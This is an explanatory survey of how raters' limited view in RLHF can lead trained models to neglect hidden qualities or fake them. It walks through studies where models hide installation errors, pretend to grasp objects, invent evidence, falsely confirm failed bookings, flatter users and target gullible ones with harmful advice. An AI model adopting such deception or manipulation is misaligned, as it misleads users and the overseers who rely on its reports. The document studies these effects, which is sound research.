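Raters comparing two outputs may want to answer that they see no difference. Developers can forbid this answer, discard it or use it. These choices can produce very different reward models from the same opinions.

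Suppose 100 raters compare translations A and B, and 10 prefer A, 2 prefer B and 88 see no difference. Assume that each rater perceives the true difference in quality plus some random error of the kind that produces the Bradley–Terry curve, and reports a preference only if the result exceeds a threshold in either direction. Two equations then give the score gap g and the threshold η:

1 / (1 + exp(η − g)) = 0.10, and 1 / (1 + exp(η + g)) = 0.02

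The solution is g ≈ 0.85 and η ≈ 3.04. A standard reward model, which recognises only "A" and "B", may arrive at a different gap:

| Treatment of the 88 raters | Preference for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Discard their answers | 10 to 2 | 1.61 |
| Make them choose, and they flip a coin | 54 to 46 | 0.16 |
| Make them choose, and they follow a faint hunch | 70 to 30 | 0.85 |

Discarding the 88 answers makes the gap look almost twice as large as it is, because the reward model is then trained on data in which five raters prefer A for every one who prefers B, with no record that most raters saw no difference. Forcing a choice works perfectly if the raters have hunches that lean the right way, but if they have no hunch, as Luce's strict rule implies, it removes most of the difference from the data.

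Raters who are forced to choose may also base their answers on something irrelevant. If raters who see no difference in quality choose the longer response 55% of the time, a reward model trained on their answers will learn a reward gap of 0.2 in favour of the longer response, though nobody thinks it is better.

Discarding ties can also leave whole tasks without training data, as it did for DPO in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*.

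A model can instead learn from ties directly. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes one based on Luce's rule, in which "no noticeable difference" means that two options are within δ of each other. Together, ties can narrow an option's score to a range smaller than the rater's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the learner already knows that translation A scores 7.2 and translation C scores 6.8. If a rater can't distinguish a third translation, B, from either of them, B must score between 6.95 and 7.05.

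However, the learner must not treat a tie as exact equality. If it did, it would conclude from the ties between neighbouring cups of coffee that all 401 were equally good.

Learning from ties also assumes that the rater can judge the quality being compared. A rater who can't read the source language may report no difference between the translations "This medicine is suitable for children" and "This medicine is not suitable for children". A learner that treats this answer as a measurement of quality will score the two as almost equally good. Raters therefore need a separate "cannot tell" button, as in FRESH, though it only helps if they realise they can't judge.

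## Whether unseen qualities drift, are sacrificed or are faked

A rater who can't read the source language won't object to a mistranslation, but that alone gives a translation system no reason to produce one. The fear that training makes a model worse in ways its rater cannot see rests on four premises:

1. The rater misses some quality that matters.
2. Training raises the rater's approval.
3. The missed quality competes with approval, or the policy can gain approval by making that quality look better than it is.
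4. Training finds outputs that do this.

If all four are true, approval can rise while true quality falls. Few people deny that raters miss things or that training raises approval. They mostly disagree about when a hidden quality conflicts with approval, and whether training will find outputs that exploit the conflict.

### Better checks and gentler training

A developer could hire raters who read both languages, and for translation this would largely work. It is harder for a system that uses many tools, because the tools can also go wrong in combination. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that a system with T tools has at least

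T + αT(T − 1)/2

qualities worth checking: one for each tool, and one for each pair that interacts, where α is the share of pairs that do. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities and 20 tools at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that anyone checks approaches zero. But this assumes that each quality needs its own check at some minimum cost. Running a finished program tests many combinations of tools at once, so coverage may hold up better in practice.

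Developers can also limit how hard they push for approval by using the standard penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible policy under that penalty multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the output's score and β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs hide a fault and therefore score 1 point higher than all the others. Training would raise their share to about 7% with β = 0.5, and to 99.6% with β = 0.1. The penalty therefore limits how far a rater's mistakes can change the policy, but the policy still moves towards whatever the rater wrongly prefers.

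### Drift

If a hidden quality has no connection with approval, training neither preserves it nor selects against it. For example, if the rater can't read the source, updates that improve fluency may also change accuracy, but the ratings don't determine whether accuracy rises or falls.

Random changes add up slowly. If each of 10,000 updates randomly raised or lowered accuracy by 0.001 on a 0–10 scale, accuracy would typically end about 0.1 from where it began. If every update lowered it by 0.001, it would fall by 10, the full length of the scale. The parameter drift in the adaptive controllers was more like the second case, because a disturbance kept pushing the estimate the same way.

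Random drift is still more likely to harm a good model than to improve it, because there are many more ways to mistranslate a sentence like "This medicine is not suitable for children" than to translate it correctly. But fluency and accuracy may draw on the same knowledge of the two languages, in which case training on fluency could improve both, so a quality doesn't necessarily get worse just because raters can't perceive it.

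### Sacrifice

The outlook is worse when the hidden quality uses resources that could earn approval. A translation system with limited computing time per page can spend it polishing the English or checking the meaning against the source. Suppose it has 10 units of effort to divide between a visible quality and a hidden one, with diminishing returns on each:

true value = √visible + √hidden

The rater sees only the visible part, so approval is √visible.

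| Effort, visible / hidden | Approval | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 / 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 / 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 / 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 / 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving from 5/5 to 10/0 raises approval from 2.24 to 3.16 but lowers true value from 4.47 to 3.16. Moving from 2/8 to 5/5 improves both. If a model starts with clumsy English, training on fluency alone may therefore help for a while before it does harm, and someone who checked only the early results would conclude that approval was a good guide to true value.

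The policy need not go all the way to 10/0. Wang and Huang build on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure. In Wang and Huang's version, the policy behaves as if it were partly maximising its evaluation and partly maximising true value. If w is the true worth of a quality, r is the weight that the evaluation gives it, and λ is the influence of the evaluation, the policy acts on these weights:

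visible quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

hidden quality: (1 − λ)w

With λ = 0.5 and both r and w equal to 1, the hidden quality has half the weight of the visible one. The policy then chooses an 8/2 split, and true value falls only to 4.24. As λ approaches 1, the split approaches 10/0.

Wang and Huang prove that a hidden quality never gets more effort than it would under the best split, and normally gets less. They say this holds for any training method, but the proof assumes that the policy acts as if it were maximising such a weighted sum with a fixed amount of effort. The result also compares the policy with the best split, not with earlier versions of itself. If training tripled the system's productivity, giving it the equivalent of 30 units of effort, the same weights would split them 24/6. The hidden quality would get 6 units instead of the original 5, though the best split would give it 15.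 A hidden quality can therefore improve steadily while being neglected, and a developer who only compared new models with old ones would miss the neglect.

#### How bad it can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimizing an incomplete objective makes the outcome worse than leaving things alone. They describe the world as a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The person gives a machine a fixed objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps raising its score until it is as close to the maximum as possible.

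If the process settles, every attribute that the objective leaves out ends at its floor. If one ended above its floor, the machine could still increase its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that counts. The 10/0 row of the table is an example, with a floor of zero effort.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may be harmless. If true value were the sum of the visible and hidden qualities, 10 visible and 0 hidden would be worth as much as 5 of each. Serious harm requires two further conditions. The first is, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. This holds, for example, if each attribute matters less as it increases, the resources needed to increase it never become negligible, and both value and resource use add up across attributes. The second is that some omitted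 attribute can fall low enough.

Suppose that visible + hidden can't exceed 0, and that

true value = 2 − exp(−visible) − exp(−hidden)

When both attributes are at 0, the true value is 0. If the hidden attribute can fall only to −1, the machine ends with the visible attribute at 1 and the hidden one at −1, and the true value is about −1.1. With a floor of −3 the true value is about −18, and with a floor of −5 it is about −146. The visible attribute rises each time, but it can add less than 1 to the total however high it goes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under the two conditions, the final true value can fall below any level, whichever attributes the objective includes and whichever method the machine uses. They also prove a converse, that if the first condition fails, some incomplete objective and some path of improvement avoid lasting loss.

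How far a hidden quality can fall depends partly on whether the rater has a dead zone or a blind spot. With a dead zone, the policy loses approval once the damage becomes noticeable, which limits the decline if the rater compares each version with a fixed standard. A blind spot has no such limit, so the quality can fall as far as the task allows. The potential harm is small in a clumsy but accurate translation, but much larger when an assistant can delete a user's files.

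The theorem's weakness is that it assumes unlimited optimisation of a fixed objective, whereas real developers stop training, change their reward models and respond to complaints. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small steps can reliably help if the objective contains whatever the person currently cares about most at the margin, and if the machine lowers other attributes only to serve that objective. In the effort example, the steps from 2/8 to 5/5 help in this way. The person must then change the objective before further steps do harm, which requires knowing the level of the hidden attribute.

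### Concealment

A policy can also gain approval by hiding a fault. Suppose a translation system is unsure of a phrase and can either add a note saying so or translate it smoothly without one. If the rater can't read the source and prefers translations without notes, training teaches the system to omit them. The translations may stay just as accurate, but readers can no longer see which phrases are uncertain.

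Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of how this happens. The policy sees the full state of the world, but the rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and has to guess the rest. B(s | o) is the probability that the rater assigns to a course of events s after seeing o. If G(s) is the true value of those events, the observation looks to the rater as if it were worth

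G_obs = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

which is the average value of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the rater thinks it is. The rater then compares two runs by the Bradley–Terry formula, using these apparent values instead of the true ones. With unlimited comparisons, and if each course of events always produces the same observation, standard RLHF learns G_obs up to a constant. It therefore favours the policy that looks best on average.

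#### The hidden error message

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant is installing software on a user's computer. It can skip a difficult component called CUDA, try to install it normally, or try to install it with a command that discards error messages. The rater sees only the log. An empty log may mean that the assistant skipped CUDA or that it failed to install it and hid the error.

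Suppose a working installation is worth 6, a skipped one 0, a failure with an error message −2 and a hidden failure −4, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Suppose also that half of all attempts succeed. A trusting rater thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of being a hidden failure and otherwise means the installation was skipped, so the rater values it at −0.4. A suspicious rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 80% and values the log at −3.2.

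| Action | True value | As it looks to the trusting rater | As it looks to the suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the component | 0 | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| Install, show errors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Install, hide errors | 1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The trusting rater rewards the policy for hiding errors, even though hiding them is worse for the user than showing them. In this example, the policy switches to showing errors once the rater thinks at least half of empty logs conceal a failure.

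Suspicion doesn't always solve the problem. In another of their examples, the assistant tries to install NumPy, which normally prints nothing when the installation succeeds. The assistant can also ask for a detailed log, which proves success but is a nuisance to read. Suppose a quiet success is worth 6, a detailed one 5, a skipped installation 0, and a failure, which always shows an error, −2. Again half of all attempts succeed. The quiet installation then has the highest true average value, at 2, compared with 1.5 for the detailed one and 0 for skipping.

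The quiet installation never looks best, however much the rater trusts empty logs. If the rater thinks that only 10% of empty logs mean success, an empty log looks worth 0.6. The quiet installation then looks worth −0.7 on average, compared with 1.5 for the detailed one. If the rater thinks that 90% of empty logs mean success, an empty log looks worth 5.4. The assistant then does best by skipping the installation, because skipping always produces an empty log, while a real attempt sometimes produces an error.

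#### Why one of two faults must appear

Lang and colleagues name two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a truly optimal one. In *deceptive inflation*, the rater overestimates the policy more than the optimal one and the policy looks better, as when it hides the CUDA errors. In *overjustification*, the rater underestimates the policy less than the optimal one but its true value is lower, as with the detailed NumPy log. They prove that if RLHF settles on a policy that looks best but isn't, and no truly optimal policy looks best, the chosen policy must show at least one of the two.

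The reasoning is short. Let J be a policy's average true value, J_obs its average apparent value, E⁺ the average amount by which the rater overestimates it and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then for any policy

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The chosen policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. Since J_obs − J equals E⁺ − E⁻, the chosen policy must also have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. A higher E⁺ together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with a lower J is overjustification. For the policy that hides the CUDA errors, J_obs − J is 2.8 − 1 = 1.8, all of it overestimation.

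The theorem shows what must have happened if RLHF has gone wrong and the other assumptions hold. It doesn't show that RLHF will go wrong whenever a rater's view is limited. If the best policy also looks best, there is no problem, as when the suspicious rater judges the CUDA installation. The gap between J_obs and J depends on what the rater knows about the policy, as well as on what the rater can see. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing any of its work, so J_obs would equal J. Real raters know much less about the policy they are judging. "Deceptive" describes only the effect on the rater, and the proof doesn't require the policy to intend to mislead.

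#### What remains when the developer models the rater correctly

A developer who knows that an empty log is ambiguous might try to correct for it, so Lang and colleagues asked how much a learner could infer from the ratings if it had an exact model of the rater's beliefs. If a change to the true values leaves the rater's expected value the same for every observation, the rater makes the same choices, so the change can't be detected from any amount of feedback.

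For instance, a successful CUDA installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant discarded error messages. If the rater considers both cases equally likely, only the average of their values can be inferred from the ratings. An average of 6 could mean 6 for each, or 2 for the normal installation and 10 for the one that discarded errors. A learner that inferred the second pair of values could learn to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the rater.

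Sometimes the structure of the task removes this ambiguity, because the value of a whole run must be the sum of the values of the states it passes through. In the NumPy example, this means the ratings and the rater's beliefs together determine the true values. Lang and colleagues tried four small cases with simulated raters. Standard RLHF chose the wrong action in all four, and a version given the rater's beliefs chose the right one in three. They attribute one of those three to luck, since the theory did not determine the answer. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. The method still requires someone to find out what a real rater believes on seeing a log of several thousand lines.

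Standard RLHF may show the reward model more than the rater saw, which is part of the problem. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that a reward model trained on only what the rater saw would avoid this mismatch, and could in theory then judge complete runs correctly.

Concealment also depends on what the learner does with the feedback. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies an assistant that aims to satisfy the person's actual preferences, which only the person knows. The assistant treats the person's choices as evidence about those preferences, not as the thing to maximise. In one example, also about installing CUDA, the best solution reveals the error message. So a rater's limited view does not necessarily lead an assistant to hide things, but it does create an incentive to hide them when training simply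 maximises predicted approval.

### Whether training finds what the rater will believe

All these results describe the policy that would score best, which training may never find. Those who expect training to find it, at least for capable models, point out that predicting a rater's answers most accurately requires predicting the rater's mistakes too.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what the camera would show after each of many sequences of actions, then carries out one whose predicted footage people would like. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce footage that looks just as good.

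The developers could try to solve this by training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can only train it on cases where people know the answer, and two kinds of reporter would do well on those. A direct translator reports what the system's internal model implies about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. If people label every training case correctly, both give the same answers and training favours neither. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the direct translator's answers differ from those labels, while the simulator's match them all. The errors therefore push training towards the simulator, which would report that the diamond is safe when someone has tampered with the camera.

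Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so they had to account for the simulator as long as nobody could rule it out. They don't claim that training will produce it.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines a company that trains a single model on human feedback across a wide range of difficult tasks until it can do scientific research. She argues that a model that capable would understand its raters well, including their biases. Whenever the raters were wrong, it would get more reward by telling them what they believed than by telling them the truth. It might also improve what they notice while worsening what they don't, for example by making a supply chain more efficient day to day but less able to survive a rare crisis. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game".

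Her scenario assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training works well enough to produce such a model, and that companies take only basic precautions. She made the first and last assumptions to keep the discussion clear, and did not necessarily believe them. She accepts that flattery and neglected details would not be catastrophic in themselves. Her main concern is what a model with this strategy would do once people could no longer supervise it.

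Cotra thinks it is risky to hope, as some people do, that training would settle on honesty because it is a simpler or more natural strategy, even if deceit scored slightly better. Training would have to be powerful enough to produce an excellent scientist, yet too weak to find a strategy that consistently scores higher. Even if the developers removed every case where deceit scored better, honesty would only score as well as deceit.

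#### The case that training need not create a pursuit of approval

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model trained with reward need not come to seek reward. Reward makes the behaviour that preceded it more likely in similar situations. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the calculations that led the robot to recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in. Those calculations were mostly about rubbish. Training would strengthen calculations about getting the button pressed only if the robot was already using them to choose its actions.

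Training keeps whatever earns the most reward. Turner argues that this favours policies that seek anything that always accompanies reward just as much as policies that seek reward itself. If a robot earns reward only when rubbish goes into the bin, a policy that aims at tidiness earns as much as one that aims at reward. He also compares training with evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about many other things.

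This reply assumes that reward matches how well the policy does the task, which isn't true when the rater makes mistakes. In the CUDA example, the trusting rater approves of hidden errors more than visible ones, so a policy that always reports honestly scores lower. Turner's argument still limits what follows from this. If the policy discards error messages in the first place, training can strengthen that habit without creating any general aim of pleasing the rater.

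How quickly a policy learns a trick depends heavily on how often it tries the trick at the start. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the policy chooses between two actions, and training raises the probability of the one that scores better. The time for a rare but higher-scoring action to become the usual one is roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is its initial probability. An action that the policy initially takes once in a million attempts needs nearly 1,000 times as long as one that it takes once in a thousand. A trick that the policy never tries gets no reinforcement.

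This protects best against elaborate deceptions, such as faking camera footage. Programmers commonly discard error messages for harmless reasons, so a language model trained on a lot of code will probably try it. A policy can also reach a more serious deception gradually, if leaving out a small warning gets slightly more approval and leaving out a larger one gets slightly more again.

Turner restricts his argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, and says he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a language model that has already learned from human text. Such a model has information about raters and rewards before it receives its first reward, so it may already make calculations about approval that training can strengthen. The argument doesn't cover Christiano and colleagues' security system, because that system explicitly searches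 for actions that people will judge favourably. According to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The poster asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad that range is.

Much of this dispute is about what a policy aims at. The aim makes no difference to a user with a broken installation, but it matters when circumstances change. Suppose two policies produce the same logs, but one discards error messages only out of habit and the other does it to win approval. The developer then gives raters the full record of every command and tells both policies so. The first policy would keep discarding error messages until raters caught it and training removed the habit, while the second would stop at once and look for something else the raters couldn't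 see.

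## Experiments on models trained by limited raters

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. People had watched pairs of short video clips and chosen the clip that came closer to the goal, and the robot learned from these choices through RLHF. The same method taught a different simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

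On video, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, and this dealt with the problem.

The robot's behaviour is an example of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, but it didn't require any intention to deceive. Training began with random movements. If the hand sometimes stopped in front of the object, people probably preferred those clips to ones where it missed altogether, and training made the movement more common.

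This evidence is anecdotal, because OpenAI didn't report how often the behavior happened. Raters always chose between two clips, so we can't tell from this case whether finer feedback would have helped. The white lines reduced the raters' blind spot, but OpenAI published no measurements from before and after the lines were added.

### Answers and programs that mislead people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training changes people's ability to spot errors. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model picks one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for its choice. In the second, it writes a program to solve a problem, and the program counts as correct only if it passes all of the benchmark's tests (34 on average).

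Wen and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters with three automatic rewards. For question answering, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in the same task, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, and 0 otherwise. This rule's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with people's verdicts, while different people's verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other.

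Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For question answering, 35 native English speakers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. For programming, 10 students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and none saw the same question twice.

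Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but approval rose:

| Training reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

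The false positive rate here covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the errors being compared are on the same questions.

The first two columns show roughly where the extra approval went. If correctness stays the same, approving one more output raises the error rate if the output is wrong and lowers it if the output is right. The increase in approvals of wrong outputs is therefore half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate, and the increase in approvals of right outputs is half of the approval change minus the error-rate change. For programming, these come to about 14 points and zero, so almost all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward for question answering, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of right answers fell by about 5, leaving evaluators with a higher error rate than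 they would have had by tossing a coin.

The evaluators worked at least as hard when judging the trained model. In question answering, they used the full three minutes for both models. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain because it comes from only ten people, with a p-value of 0.049.

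The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the argument sometimes ended up supporting the other answer. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the trained model invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

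The programs became harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. In one example, evaluators found the original model's mistake easily because it was in a short function of its own. They couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they wrote tests for it, and it passed them all. But it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%.

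#### Training on the right answers

To check whether reinforcement learning itself was the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models on an oracle reward. This reward depended only on whether the answer was right or the program passed every test. They evaluated these models on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards.

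This suggests that the flaws in the rewards caused most of the harm. For question answering, though, the control changed two things. The oracle reward checked the answer more accurately than the other rewards did, but it also ignored the argument. The arguments therefore stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A better control would have rewarded convincing arguments only when the answer was right. The programming control doesn't have this problem, because both rewards depended only on tests. With the oracle reward, evaluators became more confident about programs, and their confidence was better calibrated.

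Wen and colleagues didn't vary how coarse the feedback was, and they suggest testing whether finer feedback would be harder to exploit. They also didn't vary the evaluators' skill or time, so the study can't show how much the effect would shrink if evaluators had, say, half an hour per question.

Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended sophistry" because the developers hadn't prompted or deliberately trained the models to mislead. The study has little evidence on whether the models themselves aimed to mislead. Wen and colleagues did try a probe, a small classifier used to detect signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own programming model. That model may have had no internal record that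 its programs were wrong, or the probe may have targeted the wrong signal.

#### Criticism of the training set-up

Other researchers have treated these results as evidence about ordinary RLHF. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, calls them a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of the effects of a flawed reward. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that the training differed greatly from ordinary RLHF.

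In question answering, the reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. Without the passage, they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't detect whether it matched the passage, just as a rater who can't read the source language can't judge a translation's adequacy. The human evaluators had the passage but little time to use it.

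The policy usually lacked the information it needed to answer too, because the code cut each passage to 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough to answer the question. In those cases the policy could only guess and then defend its guess. When they reran the original training, the resulting models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

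They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both the policy and the reward model the whole passage. This required Llama 3.1, a newer model that could handle longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions.

| Version | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 52% | about 50% |
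| Whole passage, new model, new prompts | 49% | 72% |
| Shortened or missing passage, new model, new prompts | near chance | near chance |

In the second version, the reward and accuracy rose together, so training made the model better at the task.

The third version of Chandna and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their claim that the missing text caused all of the reward hacking, meaning a rise in reward without better performance on the task. The text was missing again in that version, but accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts must account for part of the difference. But they counted something as reward hacking only if accuracy fell, a definition that would miss a policy that gains approval without improving because its reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance.

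According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the reward models' flaws were deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information. This is partly fair, because a person with three minutes can't check a long passage properly. However, their paper didn't mention that the passages were missing or shortened, and it described the training as standard. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it read the document.

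The criticism seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces misleading models, at least for question answering, but it doesn't explain away the human results. Chandna and colleagues retrained a model with only one of the three rewards and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often their more accurate model would mislead people when it was wrong. They barely tested the programming task, though they did find that the experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. A simpler explanation for why people accepted bad programs is that training rewarded passing simple tests and people relied on simple tests.

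The results are still evidence that exploitation can carry over from an automatic rater to people. The policy received no human judgments during reinforcement learning, but it became better at convincing people, including evaluators who had a passage that the reward model lacked.

Comparing the second and third versions in the table comes close to testing a rater's blind spot. But Chandna and colleagues restored the passage to the rater and the policy together, so we can't tell which change mattered more. If only the reward model had received it, the policy would still have had to guess most of the answers, and a reward model without it might still have preferred a good argument for the wrong answer, even if the policy had the passage.

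### Simulated users with two buttons

A chatbot company can collect thumbs up and thumbs down from its users at almost no cost. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what training on such ratings might do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they gave a thumbs up to those the simulated users judged especially good and a thumbs down to those they judged especially bad. They then trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, the method for learning from single approvals, and repeated the process.

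They designed four settings in which some harmful responses would please the user:

| Setting | What pleased the user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a ticket | No mention that the booking had failed | To say that it had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
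| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown almost none of it outside the risky-choice conversations. Similar training had similar effects on Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

Only the booking assistant clearly relied on something the user couldn't perceive. Users saw its messages but not its attempts to use the booking tool, so a false confirmation looked the same as a true one. In the therapy and political settings, users could see exactly what the chatbot said. The problem was that they approved of it, so better perception would not have helped.

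#### Targeting a minority

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tested what happens if most users give sensible ratings. They made some users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the rest independent. The chatbot received some background on each user. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, it learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even in versions where the background didn't say outright that these users were gullible.

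A model gets the highest approval by giving harmful responses only to gullible users. Suppose, for example, that a harmful response gets +1 from gullible users and −1 from everyone else, and a sound response gets the opposite. If 2% of users are gullible, giving everyone sound advice averages 0.96, giving everyone harmful advice averages −0.96, and matching the response to the user averages 1. The gain over sound advice is small, but training can still produce this targeting if the conversation reveals whether the user is gullible.

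A few raters who can read the source language can teach a translation system to be accurate, but a few users who reward bad advice can likewise teach a chatbot to give it to them. It is harder for a model to single out paid raters in this way, because it usually has no information about who will rate its output.

#### Safeguards and reasoning

Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour to the training data. The examples had little effect on the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data, but they improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. These tests were poor detectors of the harmful behaviour in any case, since the trained model scored no worse than the original when only 2% of users were gullible.

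The study also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but the booking assistant switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to trying to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is the closest the study comes to testing whether models exploit what a rater cannot perceive, because the filter caught the obvious lies and training then favoured a subtler behaviour that the filter often missed. The feedback had the same two labels throughout, so the study didn't test the effect of coarseness.

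Williams and colleagues looked for intent by asking a trained chatbot to reason in a private scratchpad before it replied. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. Sometimes it wrote that it was willing to manipulate the user, and in rare cases it stated openly harmful motives. The results show that training selected manipulative behaviour, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it produced its answer, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion about intent.

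The main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers chose what the simulated users would like, and they admit that the risky-choice setting is unrealistic. They argue that the targeting result makes this less important, since only a few real users would need to behave like the simulated ones. They also cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence from real people, but that evidence is weaker now that the study's training set-up is in doubt. The harm wasn't significantly worse with conversations of up to ten steps than with one or two, though this may be because the longer training was unstable.

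### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A few months later, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

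OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a ChatGPT update's sycophancy partly to user ratings. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and the use of more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable responses, so they probably made the shift worse.

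The ratings also affected the decision to release the model. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and compared measures such as their ratings and usage patterns, with good results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. A trial that relies on users' ratings is a poor check on a model trained to please users, because the trial and the training will miss the same problems.

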